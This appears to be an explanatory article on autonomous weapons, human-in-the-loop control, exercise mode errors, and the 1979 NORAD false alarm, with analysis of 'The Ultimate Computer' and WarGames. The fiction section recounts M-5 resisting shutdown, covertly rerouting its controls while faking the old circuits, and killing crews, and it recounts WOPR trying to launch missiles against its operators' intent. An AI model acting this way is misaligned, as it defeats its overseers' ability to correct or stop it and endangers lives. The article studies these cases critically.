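# When a Machine Treats an Exercise as Real Combat: Autonomous Weapons and Human Control in Fiction, Accidents and Policy

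## Autonomous weapons, human control and military exercises

Armed forces practise for attacks by imitating them, and sometimes a weapon, a warning system or its crew treats the imitation as a real attack. Real weapons also sometimes go off during exercises that everyone expected to be harmless.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, uses the term *unintended engagement* for an attack on people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. People made such attacks by mistake long before computers were involved. Automation moves some of the decisions before a shot from people to machines, and a machine has to be given the information that the enemy in an exercise is simulated.

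### What makes a weapon autonomous

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find it in documents from the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, or even much of a computer. Lundgren and Wood note that it covers missiles that home on radar transmitters, systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and even landmines, all of which armies have owned for decades.

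The most important word in the definition is "selects". A homing missile steers itself, and sometimes can't be called back, but it falls outside the definition if a person selected the aircraft it is chasing. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) argues more generally that calling a machine autonomous means little without specifying which task it performs alone.

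In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence adopted a stricter definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". This allowed it to announce that it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. Lundgren and Wood suspect that this wording had a political aim. Scharre and Horowitz worried about the opposite mistake, a definition so wide that it covers large parts of existing arsenals and misses what is new about future machines. The wide definition is better for studying accidents, because a gun that picks its targets by a few fixed rules can shoot at the wrong aircraft without understanding anything.

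### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons sort systems by a person's role in the "loop", the repeating cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and attacking.

With a *human in the loop*, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. A fighter pilot who fires a missile at a distant aircraft is in the loop. Scharre and Horowitz note that at long range the pilot cannot see the other aircraft, even in an image. The pilot decides using radar data, the aircraft's height and speed, some sense of the wider situation, and the result of *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a radio query to which friendly aircraft send a coded reply. Errors in the instruments can therefore lead the pilot to make the wrong decision.

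With a *human on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, can work this way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it with two larger American air-defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, among weapons that can pick and attack targets, under defined conditions, without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised defences of this kind. These weapons fire without waiting for approval because an incoming missile may arrive before anyone could give it. The crew also has little time to stop a mistaken shot. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the crew may not prevent the first one, though it can shut the weapon down before it fires at anything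 else.

With a *human out of the loop*, no person approves the attack or can stop it. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. It searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into one when it finds it. The people who launched it know what kind of object it will hit, but not which one. Some authors also call this "off the loop" (e.g. DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*).

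Sources differ on how "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" correspond to "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous". In the US directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, which corresponds roughly to a human in the loop. The directive calls on-the-loop weapons "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, and its glossary counts them as autonomous. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on the subject, instead applies "semi-autonomous" to on-the-loop systems and classes the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as out of the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites the US directive but equates its "autonomous" with "out of the loop" and contrasts that with supervised weapons, a contrast that the directive's glossary does not support.

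Much of this disagreement is about labels, but the dispute over the Phalanx is also about whether someone with a stop button and no time to press it is supervising anything. *Warfare* classes the gun as it does because a person's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) reasons similarly when it applies "fully autonomous" to weapons that nominally have a supervisor but get very little supervision. It seems clearer to establish first who was watching and had the means to stop the weapon, and then whether that person had the time and information to use those means.

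The same weapon can be used with different degrees of human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The company markets it with an "operator on the loop", who oversees an aircraft able to carry out the whole mission alone. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who has to approve or call off each attack, which puts the operator in the loop. US policy allows either arrangement, because it does not generally require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 even foresees a shift from people who initiate actions to people who monitor actions that AI initiates, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting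 Military Targets*.

The human role in operating an autonomous weapon depends partly on settings and standing orders. People can be mistaken about how a weapon is set, and exercises add another setting they can be mistaken about.

### How much of an exercise is real

In one kind of exercise, the enemy exists only as data. A computer sends simulated aircraft, ships or missiles to the consoles that the crew would use in war, and the crew detects them, reports them and simulates shooting them down. A navy can do this with a ship tied up in port. But the consoles may be connected to working telephone lines and weapons. If the simulated data spread further than the organisers planned, they will look like a real attack to whoever receives them.

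Other exercises use real ships, submarines or aircraft and real sensors, but no live weapons. In the anti-submarine training that the U.S. Navy describes, crews find and track a submarine, then attack it with exercise torpedoes, which carry no warhead, or with simulated weapons. The crew does what it would do in war until the last step. Safety then depends on whether the torpedo in the tube is an exercise torpedo, or on whether everyone in the chain of command understands that "fire" means "pretend to fire".

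In a *live-fire exercise* the crew fires real ammunition at practice targets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gunnery Officer* describes two such targets for naval guns. The Williams sled is a 26-foot catamaran towed by tugs. The Septar is an 18-foot remote-controlled boat for practice with inert shells. Its controllers follow it by eye, which limits it to calm seas and to about five nautical miles from the control vessel. Seapower's *Seaborne Targets Depot Team Demonstrates Contribution to Readiness* explains that targets at sea are typically orange so that people can easily identify them. The color helps a gunner with binoculars but not a radar, which registers only an object's size, distance and speed. A towed target is also attached by cable to a friendly vessel or aircraft.

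### Wrong mode, wrong object

Two mistakes can turn an exercise into an unintended engagement. The first is a *mode error*, in which a person or machine acts as if the system were in another mode, for instance live instead of exercise. A crew may mistake a drill for an attack and respond with real weapons or alerts. It may also mistake something live for part of the drill, and then ignore a real attack or press the button of a loaded weapon, believing that the button does nothing.

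An *identification error* is mistaking one object for another, such as a friendly aircraft for a hostile missile. It can happen even when everyone knows whether they are in an exercise or real combat. In a live-fire exercise, for example, the crew knows that it is an exercise, knows that the ammunition is real and intends to fire, but the gun may lock onto the aircraft towing the target. Identification errors also happen in war.

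A crude test usually separates mistakes about the mode (exercise or real combat) from mistakes about the object, which is to ask what timely warning would have prevented the shot. If the warning is "this is a drill" or "that missile is live", the mistake concerned the mode. If it is "that one is ours", the mistake concerned the object. The distinction matters because the two kinds of mistake have mostly different remedies. Better radar or a more reliable IFF set reduces identification errors but doesn't help a crew know whether they are in an exercise. Clearly announcing an exercise doesn't protect the pilot of an aircraft towing a target if the aircraft is mistaken for the target.

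In the literature on autonomous weapons, the closest match to this distinction is in a 2016 paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* includes a chart of possible causes of failure. The chart lists civilian objects that a weapon may falsely identify as targets and, separately, a change after launch in the context that justified lethal force. Exercise status is a special case of such context. UNIDIR adds that a failed system may keep working, but in a very altered way. A mode error can occur even when every component does what its designers wanted. The weapon detects the target, tracks it, fires and hits, but in a situation where it should not have fired.

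### Why a drill is hard to recognise from the inside

*Exercise status* is the information that an event is a drill, a test or a simulation. Organisers of a drill try to prevent even an experienced crew or a sophisticated computer from working this out from the display, because a crew that can tell a drill from an attack learns to handle drills rather than real attacks. A more realistic drill therefore trains the crew better but makes it harder to tell from the display whether an attack is real.

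Some simple arithmetic makes the point exact. Suppose, with invented figures, that of every ten alarms of a certain kind one is a real attack and nine are drills. The odds that an alarm is real are then 1 to 9. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising odds in the light of evidence, reads:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the attack is real ÷ probability of the evidence if it is a drill)

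If the drill reproduces the display perfectly, the crew is equally likely to see a given picture in both cases, so the fraction in brackets equals 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9. Looking at the screen for longer or using a better computer to read the same data does not help, because the data contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases.

The status therefore has to come from another source, such as a second sensor. Suppose this sensor is independent of the first and shows an attack 99% of the time when the attack is real and 1% of the time when the alarm is false. If it shows no attack, the fraction is 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or 1/99. Multiplying 1/9 by 1/99 gives 1/891, so the odds that the attack is real fall to 1 to 891. If it does show an attack, the fraction is 99 and the odds rise to 99 to 9, or 11 to 1.

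This works only if the two readings are independent. If the exercise computer feeds its invented missiles to both sensors' displays, the second display will agree with the first whether or not anything is in the air. The fraction is then 1 again, and the crew has learned nothing from the second display, though it will probably feel much more certain.

A switch can also convey the status, by disconnecting the launcher or by labelling every simulated track as simulated, but someone has to set it correctly. The oldest method is a briefing, in which someone tells the crew that there will be a drill. Suppose that crews are told about 99 of every 100 drills, and that no real attack is ever announced as a drill. If an alarm comes without notice, the lack of notice was certain if the attack is real and had a probability of 0.01 if it is a drill. The same rule therefore multiplies the odds of a real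 attack by 100, from 1:9 to 100:9, or about 11 to 1. A crew that concludes the attack is probably real has reasoned correctly, but the more reliable the notices are, the more an unannounced drill will look like a real attack.

If a second sensor detected nothing, those odds would fall to about 1 to 9. That is much lower than 11 to 1, but it still leaves a one-in-ten chance that the missiles are real.

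## Two fictional cases: "The Ultimate Computer" and WarGames

In the 1968 *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" and the 1983 film *WarGames*, a machine confuses a war game with a war. Neither story is evidence of how often this happens, since the writers invented the events. But the audience sees what information the machine, the crew and the commanders each have at every point, and investigators of real accidents rarely have such a complete account. This makes the two plots useful for practicing how to analyze a control failure.

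### M-5 and the Enterprise

In "The Ultimate Computer", the starship Enterprise tests M-5, a computer that can run an entire ship without human help. The test is a series of war games against other ships in the Enterprise's fleet. Most of the crew leaves, but Captain Kirk stays aboard with about twenty people and M-5's designer, Richard Daystrom.

In *Star Trek Re-Watch*, Atkinson and Myers (2010) describe how Kirk at first lets M-5 make only simple course corrections while two officers watch closely, and how Daystrom presses him to give it more control. M-5 then begins cutting power to some decks and drawing more for itself. Daystrom explains that the decks are empty and the machine is working properly. Before anyone can look into the extra power use, the ships Lexington and Excalibur launch an unscheduled mock attack. M-5 steers and fires faster than the bridge officers can react, so they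 end up announcing what it has already done. The attackers withdraw, and M-5 wins without hurting anyone.

The result impresses people more than it should, because the drill tested speed and tactics but did not establish why M-5's fire was harmless or whether M-5 had identified the attack as simulated. If the crew had turned the weapons down beforehand, the drill would have gone just as well with a computer that treated every shot as real.

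M-5 next changes course towards the Woden, an unmanned freighter outside the exercise, and destroys it with live torpedoes. This is an identification error. Nobody dies, and the crew now has a clear warning and some time to act on it.

Every attempt to stop M-5 fails. Kirk cannot override it from the bridge, and when he goes to switch it off, a force field throws him across the room. The engineers try to unplug it, but M-5 connects itself directly to the ship's engines, and the energy kills Ensign Harper, who is in the way. Spock, the first officer, and Scott, the chief engineer, then cut into the navigation circuits to steer by hand. At first they think they have succeeded, but M-5 has moved its controls elsewhere and kept the old circuits looking active. Kirk can't warn the other ships either, because M-5 also runs the radio. The off switch, the power supply, the manual controls and the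 radio all depend on equipment that M-5 controls, so none of them is a separate safeguard.

When four ships arrive for the main exercise, the people on the bridge realise that M-5 is treating it as real combat. M-5 fires at full power, killing 53 people on the Lexington and everyone on the Excalibur. It later justifies this to Kirk by saying, "The ships attacked this unit." That accurately describes what its sensors detected, since the exercise plan required the ships to attack. This is a mode error because M-5 lacked only the information that the attack was part of an exercise.

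People misread events too. Commodore Wesley, who commands the other ships from the Lexington, knows that this is an exercise and that a new computer is running the Enterprise. But he concludes that Kirk is behind the killing, and he requests and gets permission to destroy the ship. His mistake is understandable, because he has recently watched M-5 pass a test, and he would hear nothing from Kirk whether Kirk had ordered the attack or lost control of the ship. But destroying the Enterprise would kill the people who are trying to stop the attack.

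Kirk ends the shooting by talking to M-5. Daystrom, who has given the machine something like a human mind by copying his own "engrams", or memory patterns, into it, tries to reason with it first and breaks down. Kirk then gets M-5 to agree that murder is wrong, that it has murdered the crew of the Excalibur and that the penalty is death. M-5 shuts itself down and leaves the Enterprise crippled, with the other ships closing in. Kirk keeps the shields down and hopes that Wesley will understand. Wesley suspects a trap but holds his fire. Spock remarks afterwards that M-5 should logically have set such a trap. Lowered shields were about as likely from a trap as from a surrender, so Wesley's decision depended on his opinion of Kirk.

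### WarGames and the missile crews who refused

*WarGames* opens with a surprise drill. Crews who control American nuclear missiles receive a launch order without being told it is an exercise, and many refuse to turn their keys. John McKittrick, an engineer at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, takes this as proof that the launch centres should run without people. The WOPR, a supercomputer that constantly simulates nuclear wars and learns from them, replaces the crews.

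McKittrick has a point, because an enemy has less reason to fear retaliation if crews will not carry out a genuine order. But the drill could not show whether a crew would disobey any order or only doubted this one. To the crews, an order that follows a false alarm would look the same as the order in the drill, and in both cases no missiles are on the way. The crews who refused therefore did what everyone would want in a false alarm, but NORAD counted their refusal as a failure and removed them.

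David Lightman, a teenager in Seattle, reaches the WOPR by accident while dialling telephone numbers in search of a games company. He guesses a password, picks "Global Thermonuclear War" from a list of games, and plays the Soviet side. The simulated attack appears on NORAD's live screens, and the staff believe that Soviet missiles are coming. David's connection breaks, but after a brief interruption the WOPR keeps playing to win. Over the following days it feeds NORAD reports of Soviet bombers and submarines, and the generals raise the alert level in response. David realises what is happening, but McKittrick takes him for a Soviet accomplice.

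The WOPR finally displays an all-out Soviet strike. David and Stephen Falken, the scientist whose game David found, persuade the generals to wait until they can confirm that a weapon has landed. Three air bases shown as targets on the screens report that they are unharmed. The bases are an independent source, whereas every screen in the command centre gets its data from the WOPR.

The generals prepare to call off the retaliation, and the WOPR starts guessing the launch codes to fire the missiles itself. No crews remain in the launch centres to refuse. The staff cannot log in to cancel the launch, and they dare not disconnect the computer because the system is *fail-deadly*, meaning that the missiles launch automatically if an attack knocks the computer out. Falken and David set it to play noughts and crosses against itself. After a long run of draws, it simulates all its nuclear war scenarios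 in the same way, finds that none has a winner, and stops trying to launch the missiles.

### What each machine knows

In "The Ultimate Computer", both crews know that the battle is an exercise, but M-5, the computer that controls the weapons, does not. A reliable way of giving M-5 that information might have prevented the deaths. In *WarGames*, the people at the screens don't know that the attack is simulated. A "simulation" label on every false missile would have shown the generals that the attack was not real.

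The same label would not have helped with the WOPR, which has been playing a game all along. Unlike M-5, which treats a game as real, the WOPR does not distinguish a game from reality, so firing real missiles is just another move. Even its decision to stop at the end is about winning. It calls nuclear war "a strange game" and then offers Falken a game of chess. Neither line suggests that it has understood that the missiles are real.

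Both endings depend on generous assumptions about machines. M-5 has a conscience because Daystrom's mind is inside it, so Kirk can argue with it. Atkinson wonders why nobody tried talking to M-5 before it fired on the fleet. The WOPR can apply a lesson about futility from noughts and crosses to nuclear strategy. A gun such as the Phalanx can't be persuaded that it is committing murder or learn that fighting is futile, so its crew needs a stop button that works.

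The stories differ on where the danger comes from. M-5 wants to survive and defends itself against its own crew, a plot that resurfaced in 2023 in a story about a simulated American drone. The WOPR has no such wish. The danger comes from the people who connected a game to the warning screens, removed the crews from the launch centres and made it risky to switch the computer off. An essay on computers in the original series, *Star Trek (1966-69)*, nevertheless blames M-5's bad behaviour on its human makers, and the fact that Daystrom modelled the machine on his own mind supports that reading. According to Atkinson and Myers, the mathematician Laurence Wolfe wrote a story about Daystrom and his machine, and D. C. Fontana rewrote it to add Kirk's fear of losing his job to a computer, as a comment on the mechanisation of the late 1960s.

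### From a film to a presidential directive

In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lawrence Lasker, who wrote *WarGames* with Walter Parkes, traces the idea to a documentary about Stephen Hawking rather than to the 1979 false alarm at NORAD. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, told him that outsiders could get into supposedly isolated military computers because staff left connections open to work from home at weekends. The writers also visited NORAD and met its commander, General James Hartinger. He loved the film's message about keeping humans in the loop, and complained that the Defense Department kept pushing him to take them out for the sake of speed.

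Lasker's parents had been friends of the Reagans, and he arranged for the president to see the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. Four days later, at a White House meeting, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey answered a week later, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." In *Dark Territory*, excerpted in MEL Magazine, the journalist Fred Kaplan connects this exchange, through fifteen months of memos and meetings, to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

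That directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), deals with the interception of government communications and unauthorised access to government computers. It set up a steering group of senior officials and gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, a central role in computer security. Its published text does not address who may launch a weapon. Reagan's question could have applied to either the film's break-in or its automated launch, but Vessey's staff investigated only whether someone could hack into the military's most sensitive computers.

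The film's role in this is plausible but hard to prove. A CIA routing slip accompanying an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), dates the working group's first meeting to 29 August 1983, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, which fits Kaplan's account. But the group's task was to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, which might have needed revision anyway, and neither the slip nor the final directive mentions *WarGames*. The slip describes the inclusion of computers as a significant change and the NSA's new role as controversial. If the film had an effect, it was probably on the timing and on the decision to cover computers as well as telephone lines.

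The influence of WarGames on Congress is easier to see. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer interviewed by MEL Magazine, recalls that committees watched clips from the film while preparing the first federal laws against hacking in 1984. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, credits the film with putting more humans in the loop, but the directive does not support that claim. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with Reagan, says the president's views on nuclear weapons were settled well before and denies that any film at Camp David formed them.

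### Science fiction and opinion on autonomous weapons

Paul Scharre has written that he is continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence the debate on autonomous weapons (quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS, 2018). Supporters of such weapons also accuse the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of frightening people with its name. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the name's effect in an early survey and reported that support for a ban campaign did not change when the question called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" instead of "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons".

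She then ran a fuller experiment with Kevin Young on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Young and Carpenter write in Good Authority that they showed people a list of hit films and series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions on autonomous weapons, so that science fiction would be on their minds, and half answered it afterwards. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers. Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the most devoted viewers of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the film questions came first.

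The difference between heavy viewers and everyone else does not show that films changed anyone's mind, because people chose what to watch, and those who seek out stories about dangerous machines may already have worried about them. The effect of question order is better evidence because the researchers controlled the order, but the effect appeared only in a small part of the sample. Reading a list of titles is also a weaker reminder than watching a film, and the experiment could not remove the effect that decades of such films had already had on both halves of the sample. The experiment does count against the idea that a frightening label produces the opposition. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

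In the winter of 2022–23, Bode, Huelss and colleagues asked about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States whether fiction had influenced them (*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, 2024). In India, 57% said popular culture had influenced their thinking on whether to regulate weaponised AI, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France. About half of the Japanese respondents were unsure. When asked how it had influenced them, 42% of the Americans and 76% of the Japanese said they didn't know, with the other two countries in between. People are poor judges of what has shaped their opinions, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about cause.

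Their questionnaire offered four types of story, in which AI brings military dominance, rises up against humanity, blurs what it means to be human, or provides companionship. A story about a machine that misunderstands its situation, as the WOPR does, fits none of these types well. Respondents still brought up malfunctioning weapons and malicious users on their own. Bode and colleagues suspect that the Terminator matters less than people assume.

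Fiction may have more influence on what people can picture than on what they expect. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest and asked them to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and, separately, to say what they expected to happen. The bad futures were vivid and often came from films. In roughly a third of the interviews, a student used a film as shorthand, and one answered the question about a bad future with just "Like the Matrix!" The good futures were short and vague. Most students did not expect the films to come true, though they thought milder versions of the same problems might occur.

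## The simulated Soviet attack on NORAD's screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, less than four years before *WarGames* reached cinemas, NORAD was testing the computers in its operations centre inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, with software that simulated a mass Soviet missile launch. The simulated attack appeared on the live warning screens, and the crew could not tell straight away that the missiles weren't real. This was a mode error, because both the computers and the crew treated test data as live.

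### Six minutes in November

Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a top-secret report. The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received the report from his military assistant, William Odom, in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

According to Brown, NORAD's system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The NORAD crew began the procedures for responding to a mass missile raid. In the Pentagon's command centre, the deputy director for operations called a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings senior officers together by telephone. The next level up, the Missile Attack Conference, includes the president.

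Within a minute, officials in the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed details that could not belong to a real attack. NORAD's staff began to notice inconsistencies at about the same time. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, participants in the conference concluded that the attack was false, and nobody called the president into a higher-level one. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives eight minutes because it counts until NORAD formally stated its confidence that no attack was under way.

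NORAD launched ten fighters all the same, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers with commentary. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which the president could direct a nuclear war, also left Andrews Air Force Base, without the president or Brown.

Sources disagree about how the nuclear forces responded. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear unit had been ordered to raise its alert level. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, and The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War*, from 1981, mentions the crews of about 1,000 missile silos. Brown had better access to the facts, but he wanted to reassure the president and may have counted only formal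 changes of alert level. The accounts of bomber crews may confuse this alarm with another false alarm in June 1980, which did send crews to their aircraft.

### What the satellites and radars showed

The test scenario was realistic. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a pattern that experienced operators would recognise as an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and missiles. It appeared at several command centres at once, so it did not look like a fault in one screen. But the agreement between the screens was weak evidence of a real attack, because they all displayed output from the same NORAD system.

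The officers had a better source in the sensors themselves. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alarms of 1980, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains how the sensors check each other. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and radars on the ground then track the missile as a solid object. A natural event that fools one kind of sensor is unlikely to fool the other. Some sensors also sent their data straight to the other command posts, where duty officers could compare it with NORAD's processed version.

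On 9 November, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. The radars and satellites were working normally, but the radars detected none of these missiles and the satellites detected no matching launches. The National Security Archive puts the total displayed at 1,400 missiles, so most were presumably land-based. A raid of that size could hardly have escaped both kinds of sensor.

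Checking the sensor readings worked because the test had not altered them. The simulated attack entered the system at NORAD, after the point where some of the sensor data branched off to the other command posts.

### Why "the wrong tape" is the wrong story

Newspapers reported, based on Pentagon briefings, that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the live warning system by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD was running the simulated attack on purpose to test its new 427M computer system, and the data then crossed into the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain.

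Investigators spent four months trying to reproduce the failure. In March 1980 NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, who later met the writers of *WarGames*, reported their results to the head of the Air Force. The last test, on 14 February, had again failed to show exactly what went wrong in a device called the Message Generator Recorder. Hartinger (1980) left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

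Because the investigators could not find out how the test had reached the live display, they could not be sure of preventing a repeat as long as tests and real warnings shared the same computers. Better labels and training might have been enough if a technician had picked up the wrong tape.

NORAD had recognised this problem before the accident. In December 1979 its officers told Hart that they had recommended a separate computer for testing, but had not received one because of "lack of funds". The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the system to be tested, 427M, had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. NORAD began using 427M for warning of nuclear war in 1979, while it was still being developed. It did not expect the system to be fully ready for service until late 1981,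 five years behind schedule.

### The telephone calls to Brzezinski

The most dramatic account is in *From the Shadows*, the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, who served on the White House national security staff and later ran the CIA and then the Pentagon. Gates retells a story he heard from Brzezinski. Odom wakes Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles are in the air. Brzezinski knows that the president will have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and asks for confirmation. Odom calls back to say that the number is 2,200. Brzezinski does not wake his wife, since he expects everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he intends to telephone Carter, Odom calls a third time to say that the other warning systems show no launches.

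Gates's account was secondhand, and some of its details fit other nights better. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) documents a call that Odom received at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, but it concerned a single missile off Oregon, which turned out to be an old rocket body falling out of orbit. In a memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that the duty officer should technically have brought him into the call too.

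The false alarm of 3 June 1980 matches Gates's story more closely. It began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, Odom listened in on the conference call, and the missile counts consisted largely of twos and zeros, like the 2,200 in the story. But Gates ends his story with someone putting exercise tapes into the computer, which can only refer to November 1979. He or Brzezinski may have combined two or more alarms. The story is therefore unreliable evidence for the timing of events on 9 November, though Brzezinski may well have received a call like this on one of those nights.

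### Brown's reassurance and its critics

Brown admitted to Carter that people had made mistakes, and that the launch of the fighters and the airborne command post needed review. But he found the incident reassuring overall, because the system had corrected its errors before they could spread and its design placed human judgment "in a position to override computer mistakes".

People had to approve every step towards a nuclear launch, and according to Brown, nobody took the first one. But human judgment was effective because the officers had sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. Without those data, they would have had only a convincing picture of an attack and might have judged it to be real.

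Radar gave perhaps three to seven minutes' warning of a missile from a submarine close to the coast, so a conference lasting almost six minutes could have used up most or all of that time. Odom wrote that the October alarm had made him wonder how to spend the remaining four or five minutes.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, disputed Brown's optimism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). As the National Security Archive summarises his argument, the false alarms were "normal accidents", which result from a system's complexity and not just from one bad part or one careless person. In this view, they were symptoms of deeper faults in the command system's design, but officials preferred to blame a tape or a chip and persuaded themselves that the system was sound once they had dealt with that part.

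Sagan also argued that the same error could have had a worse result during a political crisis, when officers might have been readier to believe their screens and might have launched bombers. A Soviet missile test at the same moment would have confused them further. On 15 March 1980, for example, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines as part of troop training, and the path of one seemed at first to point towards the United States. If NORAD's test scenario had reached the screens during those launches, the satellites would have detected real missiles, although far fewer than 200.

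Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) points out that Sagan wrote without many of the papers that are now public. Brown's report, declassified in 2013, supports both sides. Staff in three places noticed the anomalies in about a minute, which counts in favour of the system. But Brown also told Carter, less than two weeks after the alarm, that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", which is the kind of confidence that Sagan criticised. The investigators went on testing for almost three more months and never found the cause.

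Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, was more concerned about the war plans. In the late 1970s American planners adopted the option of launching under attack, which means firing missiles before the incoming ones land. Blair argued in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that this weakened older safeguards, such as waiting for confirmation that an attack was real. A president who means to launch under attack has to decide from sensor data alone, whereas the generals in *WarGames* can wait to hear whether the bombs have hit their bases.

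### Moscow's protest

On 13 November the Soviet ambassador delivered a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Vance (1979), the Secretary of State, forwarded it to Carter. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger". He had read that nobody had told Carter or Brown about it at the time, and he warned that the world could come to the brink of disaster without its leaders knowing. He wrote that such errors had to be ruled out "not 99 but all 100 per cent".

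No warning system can meet that standard, but the concern was reasonable. Odom, however, called Brezhnev's protest the start of a propaganda campaign in his memo to Brzezinski, *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*. He thought the campaign was meant to exploit what the Soviets believed about Carter's attitude to nuclear weapons, and warned that it could harm NATO's coming decision on new nuclear missiles in Europe. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed. He wrote that such false alerts were not rare, that the "complacency" about them disturbed him, and that Americans would also worry if a Soviet false alarm had sent a dozen planes into the air. The hard-liners won, and the American reply dismissed Brezhnev's message as "inaccurate and unacceptable".

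Shulman's comparison shows a danger that the American safeguards could not remove. The ten fighters that took off were real, and a Soviet observer who detected them would not have known that they were responding to a computer test. After the alarms of June 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could provoke a Soviet one and start a chain reaction. An official would only say that he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

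### Moving the tests elsewhere

Brown's first remedy was a rule against connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating it in advance and warning everyone concerned. NORAD then built the separate test site it had earlier failed to get. The site, in Colorado Springs, had its own working equivalent of the 427M system, with no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain. It cost $16 million and began operating on 29 September 1980. Officials approved the purchase in under two months, though Hart and Goldwater say approval normally took 12 to 18 months.

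Tests continued on the live system in the meantime, and the rule about warnings soon proved useful. On 6 March 1980 an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and the station transmitted test data as real. Users had relied on the satellite channel to expose the November error, but this mistake affected that channel itself. They recognised it immediately because the organisers had told them about the test 72 hours earlier, switched on warning lights at NORAD and kept an open telephone line to everyone involved. The day before, a new radar that was not yet in service had mistaken one simulated missile for a real one. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), no forces reacted in either case.

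GAO concluded that false alarms like the one in November should not happen again because testing had moved to a separate site. A separate site is a stronger safeguard than a briefing because it does not depend on anyone setting a switch correctly or remembering a notice. But it protects only against false alarms caused by test data.

### The 46-cent chip

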